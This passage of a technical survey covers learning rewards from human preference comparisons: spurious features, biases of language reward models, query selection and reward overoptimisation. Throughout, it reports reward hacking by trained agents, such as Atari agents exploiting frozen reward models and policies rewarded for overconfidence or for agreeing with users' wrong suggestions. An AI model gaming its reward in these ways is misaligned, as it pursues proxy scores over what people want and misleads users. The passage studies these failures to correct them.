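| Usual key colour | 10.6 ± 2.9 | 11.5 ± 1.2 |
| Usual door position | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 1.7 ± 0.5 |

The figures are true returns over five seeds with the same comparison budget. The standard method's returns vary widely in the water tasks because it learned the spurious goal in some seeds. IMPEC did so less often. Choosing individual pairs by information gain did no better than the standard method overall, so the ranked list seems to matter. Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. IMPEC may also be sensitive to mistakes. If the new trajectory is the best but the person ranks it below the middle one, that single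 error produces 32 wrong labels. No selection method can help if every trajectory in the collection contains the coincidence.

Another approach is to ask people for a reason as well as a choice. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) represents an explanation such as "avoids collisions" as a direction in the reward model's internal space. It trains the model to score trajectories by features along that direction and to give less weight to everything else. Reward accuracy was up to 1.5 times that of the baselines when the spurious correlations in the data changed. For the drawer robot described earlier, the reason "it opened the drawer" would show which feature the person was judging, which no number of choices between the same pairs could do.

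### Biases in language reward models in 2026

Reward models for text learn from far more comparisons than robots do, yet they have similar faults. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five openly available models. Three were from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, including one that led the *RewardBench 2* ranking at the time. The others were a model from the Allen Institute for AI and an older, weaker one based on the language model DeBERTa.

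For length, they used school mathematics questions, because a correct solution can be long or short. Each question came with a wrong solution of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 and a padded correct one of about 477. The table shows how often each model scored the correct solution above the wrong one. The last column gives the result for padded solutions after a correction described below.

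| Reward model | Short correct solution | Padded correct solution | Padded, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

DeBERTa did no better than guessing unless the correct solution was also the longer one. The four newer models have the opposite bias, which Fein and colleagues attribute to training data that developers curated to remove the old preference for long answers. But the bias depends on the task, and across the varied prompts of *RewardBench 2*, all four still tended to score longer answers higher.

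The bias towards confident-sounding answers was stronger. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. When both answers were wrong, the Llama-based Skywork model scored the hedged one higher on only 0.7% of mathematics questions. A policy trained on such scores is rewarded for sounding certain whether or not it is right.

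To measure sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a user's suggestion to questions that each reward model could answer. In 24% to 63% of cases where the suggestion was wrong, the models gave the highest score to an answer that agreed with it. The older DeBERTa model was the worst, but the Allen Institute model reached 58%.

The order of options also affected scores. When a mathematics prompt listed the possible answers in a sentence, the Llama-based Skywork model's accuracy differed by 24 points depending on whether the correct one came first or last. On a set of general knowledge questions, the gap was only 2 points.

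The evidence on writing style is weaker. The researchers measured how much more likely each of 4,800 answers was under one language model than under nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but all five reward models tended to give higher rewards to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37. This could be a bias towards a familiar style, or such text could be better, since the test did not control for quality.

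### Subtracting a bias from the scores

The correction in the table works on the reward model's activations, the list of numbers $h$ from which its last layer calculates the score. Fein and colleagues averaged the activations for padded answers and for short ones, took the difference and scaled it to length one. This gives a direction $p$ that represents length. They then removed that direction from every answer:

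$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

If the score is a weighted sum $w \cdot h$, this subtracts $(p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$ from it. The correction is therefore a penalty or bonus whose size depends on how strongly the reward model relied on the direction $p$. It needs only a few hundred examples and no retraining. Average accuracy on *RewardBench 2* fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The same method nearly eliminated the average penalty for hedging and reduced some order effects, but it failed for sycophancy. On mathematics questions that the Allen Institute model had answered wrongly on its own, the model originally gave the right answer 96% of the time when the user suggested it. The method reduced this to 28% and raised agreement with wrong suggestions from 76% to 89%. Agreeing with a user is often right, and the model apparently represents helpful and harmful agreement in overlapping ways.

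Better scores also led to only slightly better selection. When each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics questions, the length correction raised mean accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. The entire gain came from DeBERTa, whose accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. None of the other four models changed by more than 0.2 points.

### Training on pairs that break the coincidence

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses a different remedy, a method called Crome that creates comparisons the data lack. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance, then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse while changing as little else as possible. Each rewrite is paired with its original to form a new comparison in which the better answer is known.

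The method also takes pairs of answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. Suppose one answer about volcanoes is long and well formatted and another is short and plain. As replies to a question about tax, both are useless, so the reward model should score them equally. With $\Delta$ as the score gap, the full loss is

$$L = -\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log\sigma(\Delta) \;-\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}} \big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

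A tied pair adds 0.69 to the loss if its gap is zero and 1.13 if the gap is 2, so training pushes the gap towards zero. Nobody has to list the spurious features in advance. Srivastava and colleagues proved that, under idealised assumptions including perfect rewrites, the error grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious features, far more slowly than in the general bound for linear rewards.

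They trained reward models on a public preference dataset and compared Crome with standard training and with RRM, an earlier method that also pairs questions with unrelated answers. With Google's Gemma 2 9B as the base and a Bradley-Terry loss, accuracy on the original RewardBench was 79.1% for standard training, 83.5% for RRM and 85.5% for Crome. Most of the gain over RRM came from safety questions, where accuracy rose from 73.1% with RRM to 84.1% with Crome. On difficult chat questions, accuracy fell from 69.2% to 65.8%.

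Another test reworded the benchmark without changing its meaning. The accuracy of a version of Crome that reads both answers together fell by 19.8% relative to the original wording, compared with 21.5% for RRM, so most of the sensitivity to wording remained. Crome did better at choosing the best of 32 answers, where GPT-4 judged its choice better than RRM's in 45% of cases and worse in 22%. GPT-4 may share some of the biases Crome is meant to remove.

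Crome needs no extra human labels, which helps when they are scarce, but it relies on a language model to identify which qualities should count. If the language model misses one, the new preference pairs don't train the reward model to reward it. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead divides the reward model's internal representation into factors that should influence the score and factors that should not.

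### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Spurious features are often correlated with each other, so a policy that can no longer gain reward from one may exploit the next. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, showed this by training Llama 3.2 3B with the Llama-based Skywork reward model and a length penalty:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens in } y}{100}$$

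Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The researchers ran four seeds for each of three values of $\lambda$. These are the results with no penalty and with the strongest penalty.

| Measure | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
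| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Multiple-choice accuracy and sycophancy did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage. Confidence probably rose because hedging takes extra words and already lowers the reward model's score. The drop in trivia accuracy is harder to interpret, because shorter answers could be less accurate even if no pressure had moved to confidence.

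Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no score on a fixed test set can reliably reveal such a shift. Their proof uses a simple model in which each answer has a length, a confidence and an accuracy. The true reward is accuracy alone, and the proxy is the sum of all three. Removing length from the proxy changes the policy's average accuracy by $-\rho_{LA}/\beta$ and its average confidence by $-\rho_{LC}/\beta$. Here $\rho_{LA}$ and $\rho_{LC}$ are the correlations of length with accuracy and confidence among the starting policy's answers. The table uses $\beta = 1$.

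| $\rho_{LA}$ | $\rho_{LC}$ | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | success with a side effect |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | bias substitution |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | overcorrection |

Only the starting policy differs between rows. The reward model, the correction and the test set are the same, so every test score is the same too. The proof relies on test answers that don't come from the starting policy, as in standard benchmarks. If they do come from it, reweighting them can in principle predict the outcome, but this becomes unreliable when the optimised policy moves far from the starting policy. The formal definition of substitution is broad, because it counts any change in an untargeted spurious feature, even a fall in overconfidence.

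A published length correction shows the same gap between testing and use. It adjusts scores according to their overall relationship with length, which reduced the average correlation between score and length across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, and among those the average correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. With the Allen Institute model, accuracy in choosing among 64 mathematics solutions fell by 3.6 points.

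Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing reward biases and found none that measured enough to rule out substitution. Twelve reported that the optimised policy improved but did not report how a stated set of other spurious features changed. They recommend optimising the corrected reward from at least two different starting models, then measuring true reward, length, confidence and sycophancy. These measurements can rule out substitution only among the features measured. In 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, replies that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter, after adjusting for model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore encourage flattery, although it did not in their training runs.

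## When the comparisons are collected and which ones are asked

Some mistakes in a learned reward show only once a policy exploits them. Comparisons collected entirely before training can't correct these mistakes, but if people keep answering questions during training, they will see clips of the exploit and can mark it as bad.

### Why later answers can rule out more

Suppose the delivery robot has learned to earn 2.5 for a scan and nothing for a delivery, which fits its early clips because every delivery there comes with exactly one scan. A new clip shows ten scans and no deliveries. The person compares it with a clip of one delivery and one scan that took the same time, and prefers the delivery. This means that

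$$w_1 + w_3 > 10\,w_3, \quad\text{so}\quad w_1 > 9\,w_3$$

where $w_1$ is the weight of a delivery and $w_3$ the weight of a scan. As the early answers still hold the sum of the two at 2.5, a scan is now worth less than 0.25. No number of early clips could have shown this. A reward of −10 for a scan and 12.5 for a delivery still fits. If the robot can deliver without scanning, that reward will teach it to skip the scan, and the next clips will show whether the person minds.

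Optimisation therefore exposes some of the reward model's errors without using any labels, but only those where behaviour scores too high. If a good behaviour scores too low, the policy avoids it, and the person may never see a clip of it.

### The first results with deep networks

Christiano and colleagues collected labels while the agent was learning. In simulated robotics, a quarter of the comparisons showed the behaviour of an untrained policy, and they collected the rest at a decreasing rate as training went on. In Atari games, the first 500 comparisons showed the behaviour of an untrained policy. The table gives the number of labels and the outcome.

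| Task | Labels | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 350, 700 or 1,400 from a script; 700 from people | 700 nearly matched training on the true reward; 1,400 scripted labels did slightly better than that |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 from people | substantial learning in most games |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 from the researchers | repeated backflips, landing upright |
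| Running on one leg | 800 from the researchers | success |
| Keeping level with other cars in a racing game | about 1,300 from the researchers | success for much of each episode |

In Atari, training on human labels often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer scripted labels. Teaching the backflip took less than an hour of a person's time.

The researchers then removed parts of the method one at a time. In one test, they collected all the labels at the start of training. The robotics runs still had 700 labels and the Atari runs had 5,000 instead of 5,500, so the main difference was timing. The agents performed poorly. In Pong, a table-tennis game, some of them learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves forever. An untrained agent loses most points, so the early clips probably contained plenty of evidence that losing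 a point is bad but little that winning one is good.

In another test, the researchers replaced clips with single moments, which made each label much less useful. They also tried giving the reward model each clip's exact total reward instead of comparisons. In robotics, this worked much worse than comparisons, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. In Atari, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

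### When a second agent uses the same reward

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested what happens when the labels stop. It used nine games, and in most experiments a script answered the comparisons according to the game's score. The full schedule had 6,800 labels, with 500 covering the agent's initial behaviour and 6,300 collected over the next 50 million steps, about half of those in the first 12 million. Three shorter schedules had 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels.

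After successful runs on the full schedule, the researchers froze the best reward model for each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. This reward model had already learned from all its labels, so the task should have been easier. But the new agents never did significantly better than the originals, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those games, the learned reward rose during training while the game score fell sharply.

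When labelling continued, game scores sometimes dipped as the learned reward rose, but only temporarily. The researchers found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models. They attribute some of the loopholes to imprecise timing, because each label covers a clip of about 1.7 seconds and doesn't show which moment earned the points. The learned reward might therefore arrive slightly too early, and an agent could collect it repeatedly without finishing the task.

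Continued labelling can't fix a reward if the labels are misleading. In Pong, human contractors prioritised hitting the ball over scoring. The agent sometimes gained by missing the ball, because the restart gave it an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors punished deaths, which the game's score doesn't, and the agent became passive. New labels also didn't fix the behaviour of Tien and colleagues' robots, even after 50 rounds.

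In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied reused rewards in more detail. They trained a simulated cheetah to run, always with 2,000 scripted comparisons in 50 rounds, and varied how long it practised between rounds. Total practice ranged from one million to eight million steps. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and used each to train five new agents.

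More practice improved the first agent but led to worse new agents. With eight million steps, nearly all the clips showed good running because the first agent improved so quickly. With one million, the clips ranged from poor to good. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model overfits to good running when the clips show little else. A new agent starts out running badly, so it needs guidance about poor running, which few of the labels cover. In Atari, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels. This kept it up to date for the current agent but may have made it less suitable for a new one.

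In a grid world with two rooms, the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. It spent most of its time there, so the comparisons provided little information about the outer room, where some learned rewards had false peaks. New agents trained on a single reward model sometimes earned almost nothing. When the researchers averaged five reward models, the peaks shrank, and every new agent did at least as well as the original agent. In a smaller grid, extra practice did no harm, so the effect depends on the task.

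Good performance by the first agent is therefore weak evidence that its reward describes the task. This may not matter if developers intend to keep only the policy, but to reuse the reward model, they need to train a new agent on it from scratch and check the result.

### How many labels timing can save

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) worked out how much a language model trained with DPO can gain from fresh comparisons of its own answers. The comparisons are "on-policy" if the answers come from the current version of the model and "offline" if they all come from the starting version.

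They measure coverage with a number $C$, and a lower value means better coverage. If $C = 1000$, some combination of features varies up to 1,000 times as much, in variance, among the target policy's answers as among the answers people compare. The target is the best policy under the true reward with a KL penalty. Let $r_k$ be the distance between the policy's weights and the target's after round $k$, and let $C(r)$ be the worst value of $C$ for any policy within distance $r$ of the target. With $n$ labels per round, the guaranteed distance follows

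$$r_{k+1}^2 \propto \frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

Each round brings the policy closer to the target, which improves coverage and makes the next round's labels more informative. Suppose the starting distance is 5 and $C(r) = e^{2r}$, which is an upper limit in this setting. If we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, 5,000 labels reduce the distance to 2.1. Another 5,000 from the new policy reduce it to 0.12, and a third batch reduces it to 0.016. Collecting all 15,000 labels from the starting policy would reduce the distance only to 1.2, and reaching 0.016 that way would take about 87 million labels. The real constants are much larger, so the example illustrates the pattern but can't be used to predict how many labels a project needs.

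In the worst case, reaching a distance of $\varepsilon$ with offline data takes on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ labels. With on-policy data, it takes roughly the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$, where $R$ is the largest possible starting distance and $C$ is the coverage at that distance. Poor coverage, meaning a large $C$, therefore multiplies the $1/\varepsilon^2$ term only when the data is offline.

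The proof assumes fixed features and answers that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. It also requires a first batch on the order of $C$ comparisons, because the first answers have to come from the starting policy. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a project that collects fewer comparisons than that in total.

The accompanying experiments are weaker evidence about timing. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, on-policy DPO improved over five rounds, while offline DPO stopped improving early and then got worse. But the on-policy version received new labels in every round, while the offline version made five passes over the first round's labels, so the on-policy version had five times as many labels as well as newer ones. In a chat experiment, an AI judge preferred the model's answers to a reference model's 32.0% of the time before training, adjusted for length. This rate was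 41.3% after three passes of offline DPO, compared with 39.8% after one round of on-policy DPO and 45.4% after three. In both experiments, a reward model supplied the labels, so new ones were easy to obtain. The ablations of 2017 test timing more fairly because they kept the number of labels equal or nearly equal.

### Before the first question

An untrained robot mostly twitches or falls over. Comparing two such clips is difficult for a person and reveals little about the task. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, therefore let the agent explore before anyone answers a question. During this phase, it receives the reward

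$$r_{\text{explore}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert$$

where $s$ is the agent's current state and $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest of the states it has visited. The agent earns more in places unlike those it already knows, so it learns to produce varied movements. This takes 10,000 steps and no human time.

Next, the person compares clips of these movements, and the program fits a reward model and starts training the policy on it. Whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE recalculates the rewards of all the agent's past experience, so the policy can still learn from that experience and the agent doesn't have to repeat it.

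With 1,400 scripted labels, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward in three simulated walking and running tasks. Without exploration, it learned more slowly on the four-legged walking task and reached a lower true reward. Adding exploration to the 2017 method also helped on two of the three tasks. With labels from the researchers, PEBBLE trained the one-legged robot to do a backflip using 50 queries, compared with 900 in 2017. Exploration accounts for only part of this reduction, since the reinforcement learning algorithm was also more efficient.

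Random exploration is unlikely to reach the rewarding parts of some games. Ibarz and colleagues solved this with demonstrations by an expert player. The agent first learned to imitate the expert and then improved using comparisons. In some runs, a program also paired the agent's early clips with clips of the expert and labelled the expert's as better. This added 1,000 labels to those from the first 500 questions without further human work.

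In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. In Q\*bert, an agent trained with demonstrations and the shortest schedule of about 1,100 labels outperformed one trained with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. Across the nine games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given performance. At the researchers' rate of 750 labels an hour, the full schedule of 6,800 labels takes about nine hours, while the demonstrations took between 12 and 84 minutes per game.

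However, demonstrations also bias the agent towards the expert's weaknesses. In the racing game Enduro, where the expert played relatively poorly, demonstrations made the agent worse. In Breakout, the automatic labels reduced the agent's performance because the expert never used the best strategy, tunnelling behind the wall of bricks.

### Choosing the next question

Once the agent produces varied behaviour, a program can choose which pairs to show. Christiano and colleagues used disagreement within a group, or ensemble, of reward models:

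1. Train three reward models, each on a different random sample of the answers so far.
2. Draw ten times as many pairs of clips as the person will see.
3. Have each reward model predict which clip the person will prefer.
4. Show the person the pairs on which the predictions vary most.

Two other criteria use the same predictions. One chooses pairs with high entropy, meaning that the prediction is close to 50%. The other is expected information gain, which measures how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about which reward model is right. If model $k$ of $K$ gives the first clip a probability $p_k$ of winning, and $\bar p$ is the average of these probabilities, the expected gain is

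$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the part that would remain even if we knew which reward model was right, because people don't always answer consistently. Here are the three criteria for four possible questions.

| Predictions of the three models | Entropy of the average | Disagreement (standard deviation) | Expected information gain |
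|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 5%, 50%, 95% | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.48 bits |
| 30%, 50%, 70% | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.08 bits |
| 1%, 1%, 30% | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.14 bits |

Entropy ranks the first three questions equally, although the answer to the first can't provide evidence for one model over another. Disagreement ranks the third question above the fourth, while information gain ranks the fourth above the third. If the first clip wins in the fourth question, the two models that gave it a 1% chance are almost certainly wrong.

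Learning more about the reward doesn't always improve behaviour. The delivery robot's first four answers showed that a parcel is worth between two and three minutes. If every parcel takes either one minute or five to fetch, the robot will fetch the one-minute parcels and skip the five-minute ones, wherever in that range the value lies. Another question about the value therefore wouldn't improve the policy.

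The ideal criterion is therefore the expected value of information, which is how much the answer is likely to improve the agent. To calculate it exactly, a program would have to refit the reward for each possible answer, retrain the policy and predict everything the new policy might do. Lee and colleagues call this intractable, and practical methods instead choose questions that are likely to change the reward model.

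### Does choosing beat asking at random?

Choosing which questions to ask helps much less consistently than collecting labels during training. In the 2017 ablations, choosing questions by disagreement led to worse performance on some tasks than choosing them at random. Ibarz and colleagues found that it was no better than random choice in Atari and slowed reward model training, so they dropped it. In the PEBBLE experiments, both disagreement and entropy helped on the four-legged walking task but not on two simpler ones. Chen and colleagues found no overall improvement from choosing pairs by information gain in their grid worlds.

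*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark with simulated people, compared more ways of choosing pairs on the four-legged task. Disagreement and entropy again beat random choice over ten runs, but picking pairs that were as different from each other as possible did not. Disagreement and entropy also produced more ties, so their advantage didn't come from more clear-cut answers. Asking more of the questions early or late in training made little difference compared with an even schedule.

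In the same benchmark, wrong labels often led to poor performance. This may be a particular problem for methods that select uncertain pairs, since people make more mistakes when the two options are close in quality. Tests that replace people with error-free scripts don't show this effect. Disagreement between reward models is also a rough measure of uncertainty. Three models trained on similar data can share an error, in which case they agree and the program never selects the pairs that would reveal it.

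Studies from 2026 on language models also differ on which pairs to label. *ActiveUltraFeedback* reports results at least as good as those from fixed datasets with as little as one-sixth of the labels. Its two new methods favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality over close calls. This fits the finding of Pukdee and colleagues that wide margins help when labels are scarce. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* chooses pairs by an experimental design criterion and proves a problem-dependent limit on the number of labels needed. It reports consistently better reward model accuracy and best-of-n sampling results than earlier methods.

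However, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares random choice with a method that first looks for prompts where the policy is uncertain and then filters pairs by their reward margin. Both used online DPO with the same label budget, and random choice was hard to beat. A possible reason is that the candidate answers came from the current policy, so even a random pair was relevant. This would also explain why *ActiveUltraFeedback* could report large savings, since it compared its method with static datasets. Before adopting a selection method, a developer should compare it with random pairs of answers from the current policy, because a comparison with old data can mix up the benefit of selection with the benefit of using current answers.

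Kim and colleagues propose a way to combine the choice of comparisons with their timing. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed set of prompts and answers, chosen in advance so that no answer's score remains too uncertain. In theory, two rounds are then enough, and the number of labels no longer depends on the starting policy's coverage. But the method requires calculating a separate design for every prompt, and their main experiments did not test it.

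### Searching for answers the reward model misjudges

A program can also look for the reward model's mistakes directly, without waiting for a policy to exploit them. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) does this with a method called REFORM, which looks for both good answers with low scores and bad answers with high scores. Finding the good answers with low scores is especially useful because a policy trained on the reward would tend to avoid them.

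To find a good answer with a low score, REFORM starts with a language model trained to give answers that people prefer. At each step, it takes the most probable next tokens and picks one that lowers the reward model's score while keeping the text fluent. Every token is likely under the trained model, so the answer should still be good. To find bad answers with high scores, REFORM uses a language model trained on reversed preferences and picks tokens that raise the score.

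REFORM does this for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model predicts most confidently. It keeps a new answer only if the reward model ranks it wrongly against the other answer in the original pair. It then adds the corrected pair to the data and trains a new reward model. On a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, this increased the number of pairs from 42,537 to 46,790 without new human labels. RRM, the earlier method that pairs questions with unrelated answers, used 340,296 pairs.

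The researchers tested the new reward models on answers with added padding, capital letters, repeated phrases or misspelled harmful words. On average, these changes reduced accuracy less than they did for models trained the standard way or with RRM, although REFORM did slightly worse with capital letters. Accuracy on unchanged answers fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on the conversation dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on a safety dataset. Each test set had 512 pairs, so the first drop was only three pairs. An AI judge rated answers from policies trained on the new reward models as no more harmful than before, and sometimes less.

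REFORM needs no human labels because it assumes that a good answer remains good after the search has altered it. If the search makes the answer worse, the low score is correct, and "correcting" it teaches the reward model an error. Pathmanathan and Huang checked the altered answers with two AI judges, but they suggest that people could label the answers instead, which would make REFORM another way of choosing which questions to ask.

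## How far a reward model can be optimised for a given number of comparisons

After collecting comparisons, a developer must decide how hard to optimise against the reward model. More optimisation makes fuller use of the information in the comparisons, but too much exploits the model's errors. Below, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $n$ is the number of answers in best-of-n sampling, and $K$ is the KL divergence from the starting policy in nats.

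### True reward rises, then falls

The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Measuring true reward with people would have taken too many labels, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised against each proxy with best-of-n or reinforcement learning and scored the results with the gold model. The gold scores are scaled so that the starting policy averages zero and the standard deviation is one.

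Two simple formulas in $d = \sqrt{K}$ fitted the gold scores well. Their coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Differentiating the formulas gives the peaks.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ | $d(\alpha - \beta\ln d)$ |
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
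| True reward at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times that at the peak | 7.4 times that at the peak |

For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, best-of-n gains most at 4 nats, where the average answer is one standard deviation better than the starting policy's. At 16 nats, the gain is back to zero.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats. It then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't hold for very small distances.

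The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much more erratic. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy score was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was nonsense about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes, which had a higher gold score than the sponge.

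### Noise alone does not make it fall

Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus random noise, both follow bell curves with an average of zero, and the noise is independent of the true reward. The expected true reward of an answer with proxy score $s$ is then

$$s \cdot \frac{\text{variance of true reward}}{\text{variance of true reward} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in proxy score is a gain in true reward. True reward never falls as the proxy score rises, because answers with higher proxy scores are still better on average.

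Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the comparisons, such as much longer ones. They suggest that ordinary noise mostly affects $\alpha$, while failures on unfamiliar answers mostly affect $\beta$. They did not test this interpretation separately.

The true reward doesn't have to follow this curve. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that true reward inevitably rises and then falls for a broad class of methods that choose among sampled answers, including best-of-n. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that this result holds only under certain conditions, and that true reward can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall before it rises. For instance, a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount never causes a fall.

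### More labels help, and more passes do not

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons. More comparisons raised the peak and reduced overoptimisation, but $\alpha$ and $\beta$ did not follow a clean pattern as the data grew, so the formulas can't predict the peak for a new dataset size.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted held-out labels barely better than chance, and optimising them hardly improved the gold score. Larger proxies needed about as many comparisons as smaller ones to pass this threshold. The researchers mention that some of their unpublished results contradict this last finding, so it may be specific to their setup.

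The threshold may exist because small datasets give too few training steps. To test this, the researchers trained for four passes over 2,000 comparisons and for one pass over 8,000, which takes the same number of steps.

| Training data | Held-out loss (chance is 0.693) |
|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 |

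The extra passes over the small datasets did not change the gold score after optimisation, while the extra comparisons improved it substantially, so the small datasets were limited by too little information rather than too little training.

The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with six billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both. This is limited evidence, from only two policy sizes, that the reward model rather than the policy determines how far optimisation can safely go.

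The choice of algorithm matters a lot if we measure optimisation in nats of KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, and it also used more before it overoptimised. A limit of 6 nats that suits best-of-n may therefore be much too strict for reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues also trained policies with different KL penalties. At any KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with and without a penalty. The penalty only made the policy settle closer to its starting point, so it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. They warn that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

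Gao and colleagues' formula also gives a rough estimate of how much fresh labels help. Suppose a developer retrains the reward model $k$ times during reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, and the distances covered in each round add up. The true reward at total distance $d$ is then higher by $\beta d\ln k$ than with a single round. At the distance where the true reward from a single round would peak, three rounds would give 2.1 times the gain. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it. It must break down for large $k$, because each round then covers a very short distance, where the formula fails.

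### A small average error can allow a large loss

How an error in the reward grows under optimisation is among the most important open problems in the statistics of RLHF, according to Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For best-of-n, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out the worst case. They measure the reward model's error by

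$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[(\hat r(y) - r^*(y))^2\big]$$

which is the average squared difference between the proxy reward $\hat r$ and the true reward $r^*$ over answers from the starting policy $\pi_0$. A developer who compares only such answers can make this error small. The loss is how far the chosen answer falls short of those from a good policy.

Suppose ordinary answers are worth 1 and the reward model scores them correctly, but one answer in 100 is worth 0.9 and scores slightly above 1. The model's root-mean-square error $\varepsilon$ is then about 0.01. The highest-scoring of 100 answers will be an overrated one 63% of the time, for an average loss of 0.063.

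The same average error $\varepsilon$ could come from one answer in 10,000 that is worth nothing but scores slightly above 1. The highest-scoring of 100 sampled answers would be that answer only 1% of the time, but the highest-scoring of 10,000 would be that answer 63% of the time, for an average loss of 0.63. A small test set would probably miss this kind of error.

Best-of-n can make an answer at most $n$ times as likely as it was before selection, so the reward model's errors do the most damage when they are concentrated in about one answer in $n$. Huang and colleagues proved that the worst-case loss grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$. A larger $n$ also makes the sample more likely to contain a good answer. The $n$ that best balances these two effects is proportional to $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$, which leaves a loss proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$.

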